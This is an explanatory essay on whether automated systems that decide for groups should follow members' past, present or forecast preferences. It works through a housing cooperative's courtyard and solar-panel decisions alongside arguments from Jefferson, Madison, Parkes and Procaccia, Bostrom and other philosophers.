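# Whose preferences should count when a group's preferences change: past, present and anticipated preferences in automated decisions

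## What it means for a group's preferences to change

Automated systems make or recommend decisions for groups, such as which posts a forum shows first, how an office heats its floors, or what a block of flats does with its shared space. They work from some record of what the group's members want. But members change their minds, and people join and leave. A system that runs for years therefore has to use people's current preferences, their earlier ones, the ones they will probably hold later, or a mixture, and these can lead to quite different decisions.

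Philosophers have long argued about this problem for a single person, usually as part of a theory of what makes a life go well. Computer scientists encounter it in research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, which has also usually involved one person and one machine. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that most looked only at alignment between two agents. Very few tried to combine the aims of several people, a gap the reviewers call "particularly egregious". Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed some of the work on groups.

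### Preferences, profiles and aggregation rules

A preference is a comparison that someone makes between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y", where A can be a person or a collective. It differs from an impersonal claim that X is better, and from a judgment that X is good, which evaluates only one thing. Rankings and ratings both express preferences, but ratings also convey their strength. A household that gives a playground 8 and a car park 3 has ranked the playground higher and shown how strongly it favours each. A utility is a number for how strongly a person favours an outcome.

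Preferences are also not quite the same as values, although McKinlay and colleagues found papers that use "preferences", "values" and "goals" interchangeably. They suggest treating values as the most abstract of the three, goals as what those values mean in a particular situation, and preferences as priorities among the options, given the goals. So a household can value quiet for thirty years but reverse its preference about a courtyard, for example because a noisy road has opened on the other side of the building.

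A member, or stakeholder, is a person whose preferences the system should take into account. The list of all members' preferences at one time is a profile, and an aggregation rule turns a profile into one group ranking or choice. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009) gives a small example. A teacher would like to cycle to the department on a fine day, while two students already waiting there would like the teacher to drive. The teacher's preference for cycling has strength +4, and the students' preferences against it have strengths −3 and −2. A rule that adds strengths gives −1, so the teacher should drive. A majority vote gives the same answer here. If the teacher's preference had strength +6, the sum would be +1 and the teacher should cycle under the first rule, but the majority would still be against it.

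Adding up the strengths of different people's preferences only makes sense if a 3 means the same for each person. Rabinowicz grants this for the sake of argument but calls it "a highly contentious claim". The same doubt applies to every average rating that a system computes.

A group's preference, in this sense, is the output of a rule applied to its members' preferences. It can therefore change when somebody replaces the rule, even if no member's preferences have changed. That is a change of procedure, so it helps to hold the rule fixed when asking what has happened to the preferences.

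### The two dates of a preference

Every preference is held at one time and is about either that time or another. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare labelled these combinations in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and Rønnow-Rasmussen adapts his labels in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. A now-for-now preference is about the time at which the person holds it. Someone who wants the doctor to tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment has a now-for-future preference (Hare's followers also write "now-for-then"). Someone who wishes they had not spent all their money on the lottery yesterday has a now-for-past preference.

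As time passes, a now-for-future preference becomes what Rønnow-Rasmussen calls a past-for-now preference, one the person held earlier about something in the present. These are the past preferences that cause trouble. If a household wanted a quiet evening in 2021, no decision in 2026 can change whether it got one. But if it wanted in 2021 for the trees to still be standing in 2026, a system deciding in 2026 can satisfy or frustrate that preference, whether or not the household still holds it. An anticipated preference, by contrast, is one that present or future members will probably come to hold.

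A person's preferences can be arranged in a grid according to when they are held and which time they concern. Bykvist (2022) introduced such a grid in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, and Moreno (2025) fills it in for an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*. A person lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. The young self favours adventure and dislikes the prospect of quiet, while the old self has the opposite preferences.

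| | About the adventurous youth | About the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Held when young | +10 | −5 |
| Held when old | −3 | +7 |

How good each period was for this person depends on which cells we count. Summing each row, which covers everything the person cared about at a given time, gives 5 for youth and 4 for old age. Summing each column, which covers every attitude the person ever had towards a given period, gives 7 and 2. Using only the diagonal cells, where the two dates coincide, gives 10 and 7. Youth scores higher each time, by 1, 5 and 3 respectively, but with slightly different numbers the choice of method could also change which period scores higher. Bykvist defends using the diagonal. Moreno thinks the rows show how well off the person is at a time, the columns show how good a period is for the person overall, and these are separate and equally legitimate questions.

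Hare also leaned towards preferences about the time at which they are held. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, cites Hare's requirement that people should have an overriding preference for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, and remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. For a group, only what members want at the time, for that time, would count, so what today's members want for the years ahead would carry no weight of its own.

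It is hard in practice to find out what anyone's off-diagonal preferences are. Moreno describes a young person who loves grapes and knows that this will wear off. Asked about having grapes in old age, the young person may well answer favourably, but the answer most likely means "I would enjoy grapes now" and probably doesn't express any wish about what the older self eats. Moreno uses this to explain away some philosophical intuitions, but it applies equally to questionnaires. If people are asked "What should the courtyard be?" without being told what period the question covers, some will answer about this summer and others about the next decade, and nobody reading the answers will know which are which.

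### Members who change their minds and members who change

In a housing cooperative of 100 households, 40 support a plan to put solar panels on the roof. Over five years, 20 households that oppose the plan move out and 20 that support it move in. Support rises to 60 households, though nobody has changed their mind. Support would also have risen to 60 if nobody had moved and 20 of the opposing households had changed their minds.

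In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) count preference change as one of three ways in which time bears on alignment. They mention both routes, saying that a group's outlook can shift because enough individuals change or because its demographic make-up does. McKinlay and colleagues also mention both, but put them in a single category, "stakeholder composition", between rapid changes of context (a care robot moving from a patient's room to a relative's) and slow changes in society (men no longer fight duels over honour). That grouping is a reasonable guide to how often a system needs checking, but deciding whose preferences count requires separating the two routes.

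Suppose the system goes ahead with the panels. If 20 households changed their minds, the people whose earlier opposition it overrides now want the panels, and they have a complaint only on behalf of their former selves. If 20 households moved out, the people who opposed the panels may still oppose them. Whether they have a complaint depends on whether leaving ended their stake, which it may not have if they paid into the roof fund or plan to return.

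The same goes for any proposal to give the old poll some weight. Averaging the two polls gives 50 in either history. In the history where minds changed, the average counts the same 20 households on both sides. If households moved instead, it weighs people who have left against newcomers who had no say in the old poll. A reason to respect a person's earlier judgement about their own home is not obviously a reason to let former residents outvote present ones.

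Rønnow-Rasmussen gives examples of past preferences held by people who are still alive and by people who have died. In the first, Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he and his sister grew up in. He is indifferent, but his sister once strongly opposed selling and has recently become mildly interested in it. Her past preference is the stronger one, but acting on it would frustrate someone who is alive and will notice. With a deathbed wish, the person who had the wish no longer exists and will notice nothing. Both count as past-for-now preferences, so the term alone does not show whether the person who held the preference is still alive.

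The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want something for tomorrow, provided they still want it then. If they change their mind, the condition fails, and Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks it reasonable to say that the desire no longer exists. That would rule out many past preferences of households that changed their minds. Households that moved away without changing their minds still meet the condition, so if their preferences are excluded, it must be because they are no longer members.

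A person's preferences can also change while what they care about stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. When they stop believing this, they lose the preference but care about their teeth as much as before.

Totals don't show any of this, and they can stay the same even when most households change sides. If all 40 supporters turn against the panels and 40 of the 60 opponents turn in favour, support stays at 40 although 80 households have changed sides. To tell the histories apart, someone has to follow the same households from one poll to the next and record who left.

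### The courtyard

The same invented cooperative faces a second decision. In 2026 the system that manages the common areas must commit the courtyard to one use for ten years, because the building work costs too much to undo sooner. Households rated four uses from 0 to 10 in 2021 and again in 2026, and the cooperative has a forecast of the ratings that its members will give in 2031. In this example, every rating is about how the courtyard should be used over the ten years from 2026, and only the date at which members hold the preference varies. The figures are means over all households.

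| Use | 2021 survey | 2026 survey | 2031 forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 9 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Playground | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Quiet garden | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Mixed use | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |

The courtyard would become a car park based on the 2021 survey, a playground based on 2026 preferences, and a quiet garden based on the forecast. If the three dates are weighted equally, mixed use wins with 19 points, five more than the garden, even though it is not the group's average favourite at any date.

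That last result does not depend on adding up ratings from different years. Mixed use also ranks above each of its rivals at two of the three dates when the uses are compared in pairs. But it never ranks first, so it would lose if only first places counted. Equal weighting is a substantive choice, because it treats a forecast as being worth as much as a survey, and opinions from five years ago as being worth as much as today's.

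The mean ratings could have changed because households changed their minds or because new households replaced old ones. The means alone don't show which happened, but they can be used to calculate how many households must have been replaced if nobody who stayed revised their rating. For the playground's mean rating to rise from 2 to 8, the ratings of 100 households must rise by 600 points in total. Replacing one household with another adds at most 10 points, when the one that leaves gave a 0 and the one that arrives gives a 10. Without any revised ratings, then, at least 60 of the 100 households were replaced within five years. If the cooperative's records show fewer departures than that, some of the people who stayed changed their minds. Depending on which kind of change occurred, the mean rating of 9 for parking in 2021 is either largely the opinion of people who have left or largely the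 former opinion of people who now give it a 3.

### How a system represents such a decision

Engineers often describe repeated decisions as a Markov decision process. At every step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The action yields a numerical reward and affects how likely each possible next state is. For the cooperative, a state might include the courtyard's current use, who the residents are and how they rate the alternatives. Building the playground would be an action.

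A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "whenever the courtyard is free, choose the use with the highest current mean rating". The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time. Designers often reduce the value of later rewards by multiplying it by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two years away counts as 8.1.

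In the standard set-up, the reward for a step depends only on the state before it, the action and the state after it, which Klassen and colleagues write as R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). They point out that a reward can instead depend on the whole history. Their example is a diner who wants dessert after the main course. Looking at the dessert alone does not show whether it came after the main course. In the courtyard case, a standard reward can reflect what households wanted in 2021 only if the state in 2026 still contains the 2021 survey.

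Designers can rarely write down a formula for what people want, so they often train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate a system's actions. The model reflects people's preferences at the time they gave the training ratings, even if nobody recorded the date. A reward model fitted to the 2021 survey and never updated would still score parking at 9 in 2026, and a policy that maximised that score would pave the courtyard even though residents by then rate parking at 3.

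Collecting new answers helps, but it can leave gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with someone who stops liking a favourite brand of mustard, and the same problem can arise with the courtyard. Suppose a household used to rank parking first, mixed use second and the playground third, and now reports that it prefers the playground to parking. Its new order might be playground, parking, mixed use, or it might equally be playground, mixed use, parking. Both orders fit the new comparison, so the designers have to ask another question or assume where mixed use now belongs.

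## Acting on what members prefer now

If the cooperative's system goes by the 2026 survey alone, the courtyard becomes a playground, whatever households wanted in 2021 or will want in 2031. Most people would probably give this answer first, and researchers sometimes assume it without argument. For example, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared language models' opinions with surveys from different periods and took for granted that models should reflect contemporary opinion.

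Present members have a strong claim. They will live with the result, and the system can ask for their consent, which it can't get from households that have moved away or haven't arrived yet. If they dislike the decision, they are the ones who can complain and get the system to change it.

These reasons are strongest when a decision is short-lived and easy to reverse, and the courtyard decision is neither. Some people who will live beside the playground in 2034 haven't moved in yet, and the cooperative can't afford to remove it before 2036.

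### Jefferson and Madison on the rights of the living

A further argument is that earlier groups have no authority over later ones. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the premise that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and take its produce but don't own it outright. If people could charge their debts to the land they occupied, he reasoned, they could use up its produce for generations to come, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. He thought the same held for whole societies, because a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

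Jefferson then worked out how long a society can bind itself. If a whole generation came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later, it could bind itself for 34 years at first, for 33 a year later, and so on. In real populations, people come of age and die all the time, so Jefferson looked for the point at which most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. Using mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, he put this at 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that debts, laws and constitutions should lapse after that, and that enforcing a law for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

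Jefferson thought that the power of the living to repeal a law they dislike was no substitute for an expiry date, since the people can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. A system that keeps using the 2021 survey until somebody objects has a similar problem. Residents who stay silent may agree with using that survey, or they may not know which survey the system uses. American lawyers still argue about a version of the problem, which Pettys calls the "dead-hand query": why should the past meanings of a constitution's words outrank those that a majority would give them today?

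Jefferson's argument gives past preferences more weight than a rule of serving only the current profile does, because it lets a majority bind everyone, including newcomers, until half of the original adults have gone. In the solar panel example, 20 of 100 households moved out over five years. If every household is equally likely to leave, half of the original ones will have gone after about fifteen and a half years, so a ten-year commitment is within the limit. But if the courtyard ratings changed purely through turnover, at least 60 households left in five years, and the limit falls to under four years. By Jefferson's reasoning, no majority in such a building, including the majority of 2026, could validly commit the courtyard for ten years.

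Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied in February 1790 that the living have a claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe them something. Madison thought the living could meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes attached to the improvements. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay them. Suppose that in 2021 households paid to resurface the courtyard because they expected to park there, and that the playground will use the new surface. Present households would then owe the 2021 households something, although a refund would seem to settle the debt as well as a car park would.

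Madison also expected practical problems if all laws lapsed on a fixed date. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would have less reason to work and invest, and those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. The only solution he saw was tacit assent, in which people are taken to accept established laws unless they expressly dissent. Tacit assent is a weak basis for an automated system whose workings few members know about, for the reason Jefferson gave about repeal.

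Madison's most damaging point is that majorities can bind minorities because people once agreed, for convenience, that they could. Unless newcomers tacitly accept that agreement, every law would need unanimous renewal whenever somebody joined. The cooperative also relies on an earlier decision. Its 2026 ratings don't determine how they should be combined, and somebody chose to average them across households rather than count first choices or give larger flats more weight. Present members can vote to change this, but they need a rule for that vote too. So even a system that serves only current preferences relies on some authority from the past. Its defenders can reasonably reply that they accept inherited procedures but not inherited outcomes.

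Madison still wanted American law to include the principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop people from imposing unjust burdens on their successors.

### People who have changed their own minds

Jefferson wrote about the dead, so his argument has little bearing on a household that wanted parking in 2021, still lives in the building and now wants a playground. The usual reason to follow the household's present preference is autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes autonomy as self-authorship and notes that many accounts of it require people to endorse their own preferences on reflection.

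Pettigrew also discusses resolute choice, the theory that people should pick the plan that best serves their preferences at the time and then follow it exactly. Someone who did this with a plan for their whole life could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. He sees no clear reason why "the dead hand of the past" should constrain people so tightly. If he is right about one person's life, a system should not hold a household to its 2021 answers without a good reason.

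It's less clear whose autonomy is at stake. If it belongs to the self at the moment of choice, present values always take priority, but then an addict who endorses the next dose at that moment counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If it belongs to the whole person, an earlier decision to restrict later choices can be part of how that person directs their life. Pettigrew leaves the question open. Either way, autonomy gives each household a claim to have its present view counted, but it doesn't show how to combine the views of 100 households, and those who are outvoted get a courtyard they don't want even if the survey is up to date.

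### A voting rule for shifting preferences

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, built a formal model in which each decision depends only on the current profile. It is a Markov decision process. Every member ranks the options without ties, the state is the current profile, and the available actions are the options themselves. When the system chooses option a, member i moves from ranking r to ranking r′ with probability Pᵢ(r′ | r, a). Given the choice, members change independently of one another, so the probability of moving from profile s to profile s′ is the product of the individual probabilities:

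P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | s₁, a) × P₂(s′₂ | s₂, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, a)

A policy in this model assigns an option to every profile, just as a voting rule does. Designers can therefore use what theorists know about voting rules to judge policies.

The paper's running example is MoveOn, an American online advocacy group that had more than five million members and only a handful of staff. The staff choose a cause and campaign on it almost at once. The campaign then changes what members care about, and therefore which cause they would want next. Current preferences are a sensible basis for these decisions because each one is soon over and members' new rankings can shape the next, whereas the courtyard gets one decision in ten years.

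The reward for each action reflects the designer's aims, which may differ from the members'. MoveOn's staff might reward consensus, or they might set a reward of 1 for their favourite cause and 0 for any other. With the second reward and no other constraint, the best policy always picks the staff's favourite, whatever the members think. To prevent this, Parkes and Procaccia look for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet some standard of fair voting. Each choice under that policy depends only on the current profile, but to find the policy the designer must still predict how rankings will shift.

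The computation is difficult because there are so many profiles. Each member can rank m options in m! ways, so n members can form (m!)ⁿ profiles. Three options and ten members give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The courtyard, with four uses and 100 households, has 24¹⁰⁰ possible profiles, roughly a 1 followed by 138 zeros.

Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by grouping members into types. Two members have the same type if their rankings shift with the same probabilities. MoveOn might approximate these types by sorting members into "moderate" and "progressive". The system then only has to track how many members of each type hold each ranking, rather than each member's ranking.

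Their small example has three members and two options, x and y. Whenever the system chooses x, members 1 and 2 each switch to favouring the other option. Member 3 continues to favour x if they already did, and otherwise switches from y to x half the time. Suppose member 1 favours x and the other two favour y. After the system chooses x, member 1 favours y, member 2 favours x, and member 3 is equally likely to favour either. If members 1 and 2 had started with each other's preferences, they would also have ended with each other's, and member 3's chances would have been the same. The system can therefore treat the two starting profiles as one. Doing the same for the matching pair in which member 3 starts out favouring x leaves six groups instead of eight profiles.

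The reduction grows quickly as members are added. With three options, ten members of one type have about 60 million possible preference profiles, which fall into 3,003 groups. If the members are split into two types of five, there are 63,504 groups. Parkes and Procaccia prove that if the numbers of options and types stay fixed, and the reward does not depend on members' names, the time needed to find the best policy grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of members.

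That power can still be large. With 100 households of a single type and the four courtyard uses, there are about 5 × 10²⁴ groups. With five million MoveOn members of a single type and only three causes, there would be about 2.6 × 10³¹ groups. Grouping makes the problem tractable in theory, but an organisation of MoveOn's size would still have to sample or round.

The model also takes as given the probabilities that preferences will shift, though Parkes and Procaccia accept that estimating them is hard. It assumes fixed membership too, which they defend by saying that in a large group people come and go while the mix of types stays about the same. That may be true of MoveOn, but it fails in a building where young families have replaced older couples. Past preferences don't count because the model's definitions leave out earlier profiles. Designers could add a history to each state, but a policy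 would then no longer be an ordinary voting rule.

### The Pareto principle at every moment

The Pareto principle forbids choosing an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Parkes and Procaccia want a policy to respect this principle in every profile. They say that MoveOn's members would be "outraged" if the organisation backed one cause when they all preferred another. A designer can easily meet this requirement by removing the forbidden options in each profile separately and optimising over the rest. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, reject the requirement for long-run planning, since an option that everyone likes less today may lead to better results later.

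The principle gives members quite weak protection. If a single household prefers parking to a playground, the principle permits parking even when the other 99 prefer the playground. A rule that always follows one particular member's ranking also satisfies it. Parkes and Procaccia therefore consider other requirements, including that no member may be a dictator in this way, and that the policy must choose an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. This second requirement gives present members real control, at least when such an option exists.

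### How recent "now" is

In practice, the preferences a system treats as current are those in its last survey or training data. If the courtyard ratings moved steadily between 2021 and 2026, mixed use would have overtaken parking as the favourite after a little over two years, and the playground would have overtaken mixed use after four. A system that relied on the 2021 survey until the next one would have ranked parking first for nearly three years after residents had stopped doing so.

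People's answers can go out of date within two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that designers usually ask people for their moral preferences only once. They asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They then trained models on each person's answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. In three of four tests, errors for the participants with the least stable answers rose with the number of questions since training. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Some of this is probably noise rather than changed values, but earlier answers were still a poorer guide to those participants' later answers than they seemed.

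Large language models may reflect current opinion better than past opinion. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how people would answer 75 questions that appear in three successive waves of the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. Both models matched the latest wave best, perhaps because people today rate models' answers during training. The comparison covers only countries whose opinions the models already matched about as well as the worldwide average did, which may have favoured the latest wave. It also can't show whether the models will keep up with future changes in opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used mathematical models and simulations to study how norms evolve when people use AI often, and warn of value lock-in when alignment doesn't adapt. Anyone who wants decisions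 to follow present preferences therefore has to plan for repeated surveys.

### A mood and a ten-year commitment

Even a new survey may record answers that members would not repeat. In the kidney study, participants asked the same question again changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and did so more often when the question was difficult. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on psychological research to argue that preferences vary with the situation, and that the passage of time can change them even when the outcomes and information stay the same.

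Such swings could easily change the decision about the courtyard. The playground leads mixed use by an average of one point per household, or 100 points across 100 households. If the survey took place in a sunny week of the school holidays, and 34 households rated the playground three points higher than they would have in November, those higher ratings added 102 points, which is more than the entire lead. Mixed use would have won in a November survey, and either result would stand until 2036.

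People also rate a decision before they have lived with it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises the usual way of training language models for this reason, since people judge an answer as soon as they see it. If the consequences come later, the first judgement can mislead. The best reason for counting the preferences of present households was that they will live with the playground, but in 2026 they have not yet experienced a summer of its noise.

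The cooperative could survey people several times over a year and average the results. This is still broadly consistent with acting on current preferences, and it fits the autonomy argument better than a single poll, because that argument is about preferences people would endorse on reflection. But someone then has to decide how long a period counts as "now". Averaging over a year evens out the effects of the weather on people's answers, but averaging over six years would include the 2021 survey again.

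### Members who want to be bound

Present members may want to limit what they can do later. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who, at 1 pm, would most like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather spend none than half an hour. Once logged on, this person will prefer the half hour, and afterwards will wish it had been five minutes. An app that cuts off access after five minutes solves the problem, but removes an option the person will want at the time.

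A group can be in the same position. Suppose that every January the households want to save for the roof, and every July they would rather spend the money on a party. A system that serves current preferences should lock the fund in January and unlock it in July. Because it checks their preferences at every step, it can't give the households the commitment they want unless the lock is beyond its control. Building work would commit them, since nobody can afford to undo it, but a savings rule in software would not.

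Promises raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the cooperative promised in 2021 to keep four parking spaces for residents who can't walk far. If most households in 2026 still want to honour this, their wish is a current preference and the system should respect it. But the promise then lasts only as long as the majority wants to keep it, and the residents who relied on it thought it would hold even if the majority changed its mind.

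Constitutions raise the same problem on a larger scale. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be compatible with a founding convention that pre-empts the consent of later citizens. A well-known answer is that a democratic people imposes such limits on itself, but this is harder to believe when the people who imposed them are dead. Rothwell (2025), in a philosophy dissertation, argues that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If that is right, a household that moved in last year could be bound to keep the four parking spaces, even though it made no promise and would rather have the playground.

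## Counting preferences that members no longer hold

If the cooperative adds the 2021 courtyard ratings to the 2026 ones, mixed use wins with 13 points. Parking comes second with 12, ahead of the playground with 10 and the quiet garden with 5. Today's residents lose a little, since they rate the playground 8 and mixed use 7. It isn't obvious why they should lose anything, because most of the people who wanted parking must have changed their minds or moved away.

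The usual argument for counting members' old preferences starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that a preference is satisfied when the thing the person wanted happens, even if the person never finds out. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of a parent who wants their daughters to be happy, whether or not the parent will know about it. If this preference can be satisfied without the parent knowing, perhaps it can also be satisfied after the parent has stopped holding it.

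### The painted wall

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Bostrom goes further and argues that a preference should count in proportion to how long someone held it. In his example, Alice and Bob come into existence as adults, live for two hours and die. During both hours, Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow. During the first hour Bob wants it to be blue, and during the second he wants it to be green. Long after they die, a painter has to paint the wall one colour. Nobody else cares which, and the three preferences are equally strong and well informed.

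If duration makes no difference, yellow, blue and green are equally good choices, because each satisfies one preference and frustrates two. Bostrom argues against this as follows:

1. It is good to satisfy people's preferences, even if they never learn of it.
2. The welfare of people who are alike in all ethically relevant ways should count equally. Bostrom calls this principle EQUAL.
3. Bob's two preferences matter equally, so a blue or green wall gives Bob half of what he wanted. A yellow wall gives Alice everything she wanted.
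4. If the painter treats the three colours as equally good, half-satisfying Bob counts for as much as fully satisfying Alice. That gives Bob more weight than Alice and breaks EQUAL.

So yellow is the best colour, and the only thing that sets it apart is how long somebody wanted it.

If a green wall were just as good for Bob as a yellow one is for Alice, then getting both blue and green would be better for Bob than anything Alice could get, and Bostrom doesn't want to reward Bob for being fickle. Ignoring how long preferences last also causes trouble when they change gradually. If Bob's favourite colour drifts slowly from blue to green, he has had infinitely many slightly different preferences, and these would outweigh the preferences of a thousand people who steadily wanted yellow.

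To work out how much duration matters, Bostrom divides each life into one-minute segments, which he calls point-individuals. A stronger principle, P-EQUAL, gives equal weight to the welfare of all point-individuals that are alike in the relevant ways. Yellow is preferred in 120 segments, blue in 60 and green in 60, so yellow wins. If two more people shared Bob's changing tastes, blue and green would have 180 segments each and would beat yellow. Other things being equal, a preference's weight is therefore proportional to its duration. Duration means experienced time, because otherwise someone who wanted to be king could fall into a dreamless sleep for thousands of years and wake up with a stronger claim than everyone else's put together.

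A critic should reject the third premise. At ninety minutes, Bob can reconsider what he wanted at thirty. If his preference for green replaced his preference for blue, he ended up with one view about the wall, just as Alice did. A painter who treats green and yellow as equally good then gives Bob and Alice equal weight, which satisfies EQUAL without reference to duration. P-EQUAL would exclude this reply, but it presupposes that every minute of a life has the same authority, which is the point in dispute.

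### Outrunning an obligation

Bostrom accepts that green would tie with yellow if Bob's earlier preference counted for nothing, but he uses the special theory of relativity to argue that it should count. According to the theory, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events have already happened, and therefore about which of a faraway person's preferences is the most recent. If only the most recent one counted, what somebody owes Alice would depend on how fast they were travelling, and they could escape the obligation with a fast enough spaceship. Bostrom concludes that the weight of a preference can't depend on whether it is past or present.

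He admits that this doesn't straightforwardly apply to a person weighing their own preferences, because their position gives them a natural frame of reference. It also doesn't apply to the rule that only deathbed wishes count.

The physics excludes one wording of the rule, but a designer who wants to follow members' latest preferences seems able to use another: "Follow the latest preference you have heard about." All observers, however fast they are moving, agree on the order in which one person formed their preferences, and on which messages have reached a given place by the time something happens there. They therefore agree on which preference this rule selects. An automated system can't do anything else, since it only has the surveys that have reached it.

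### What duration would do to the courtyard

The duration principle has an awkward consequence even for one person. Simbad, a sailor in another of Bostrom's examples, always wanted a burial at sea. In his last week, while fully competent, he decided he would rather be buried beside his wife in the churchyard. He had wanted a sea burial for much longer, so the principle seems to require one. Bostrom points out that Simbad may always have wanted a fitting end and only later realised what it was, or his later preference may have been better informed. Most people also want to be free to change their minds until they die. If none of this applies, and satisfying preferences is the only goal, Bostrom accepts that Simbad should be buried at sea.

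Now suppose that the cooperative's residents held their 2021 views for eight years, then switched to their 2026 views, which they have held for three. Multiplying each rating by the number of years gives parking 81 points, mixed use 69 and the playground 40. The cooperative would build a car park that its residents now rate at 3. They would have to hold their new views for six years in total before mixed use matched parking, and for 32 before the playground, their current favourite, matched mixed use.

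The principle also favours long-standing members. A household that has wanted parking for thirty years counts for as much as thirty successive tenants who each opposed it for one. Bostrom defends a similar result about long lives by comparing preferences to bread, which people who live longer need more of because they eat it on more days. But the courtyard will serve whoever lives beside it from 2026 onwards, and thirty years of past residence don't give anyone more days to use it.

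Measuring preferences is also a problem. Late in the paper, Bostrom leans towards counting a preference only while the person is conscious of it. Most residents hardly ever think about the courtyard. If only the time they spend thinking about it counts, one resident who broods about parking every evening could outweigh dozens who have wanted a playground for years without dwelling on it.

### Never, always or sometimes

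Rønnow-Rasmussen sets duration aside and asks whether past preferences should always, sometimes or never count equally with present ones. When they count equally, only their strength decides which to satisfy.

A preference can be satisfied even when nobody holds it any longer, though people who answer "never" may think otherwise. Anyone can understand a deathbed wish and see what carrying it out would involve. A better argument for "never" is that satisfying a preference is valuable only if it gives pleasure to the person whose preference it is. That excludes the dead, but also many living people, such as a resident who wants the playground for other people's children and will never hear whether they like it.

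The case of Tom, whose sister once strongly opposed selling their childhood home and now mildly favours it, is a problem for "Always". If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house, against his sister's current wishes, because of a preference she no longer holds. The same thing would happen with the courtyard ratings if parking and the playground were the only options. Parking would win on the combined ratings, although residents now prefer the playground by five points.

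Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between two worlds, only one of which can go on existing. In one, living beings have the pleasant experiences they want. The other is empty but contains the things its dead inhabitants wanted. If those wishes were strong enough, "always" would mean choosing the empty world, which Rønnow-Rasmussen finds hard to accept. No housing cooperative will face this choice, but the example shows that strong enough past preferences could outweigh those of everyone alive, and a building's former residents will eventually outnumber its present ones.

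The remaining answer is that past preferences count sometimes, which requires a reason for counting some of them less. One could say that they count only when they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that if satisfying a preference is good in itself, as preference utilitarians believe, the value of satisfying it can't depend on which other preferences exist. This is a serious objection to a theory of value, but a designer could ignore it and use old ratings to break ties, for example. In the courtyard example, the old ratings would then change nothing, because the playground leads and there is no tie to break.

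Bykvist suggests that how much an earlier attitude contributes to the value of a person's whole life might depend on factors such as how long it lasted, how it arose, how closely the earlier self is connected psychologically to the later one, and how valuable the thing they wanted was. Someone who counts preferences could use these factors to discount Simbad's or the sister's earlier wish without dismissing every past preference for being past. The factors would be hard to put into software, because a survey can record how long a household has held a view but can't easily show how the view arose.

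People who seem to have dropped a preference may still have it. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions that the old preference may survive alongside a new one that is now stronger. The rating of 3 that residents still give to parking may be what remains of the earlier 9. If so, the 2026 survey already counts the old preference, and adding the 2021 survey counts it again.

### Wishes meant to outlast a change of mind

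If a preference is conditional on its own persistence, it stops counting once the person no longer holds it, so no theory about its weight is needed. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. Many preferences for things we expect to enjoy are like this, but some preferences aren't conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. He strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they won't meet again and that his interest will fade. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then.

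The same words can express a preference that depends on the person continuing to hold it or one that doesn't. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers people who want to be married. Some want it only if they would still want it once married. Others think marriage is sacred and want to be married whatever they come to feel about it. Personal ideals are typically of this second kind. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years doesn't make an exception for becoming dishonest and being happy with it.

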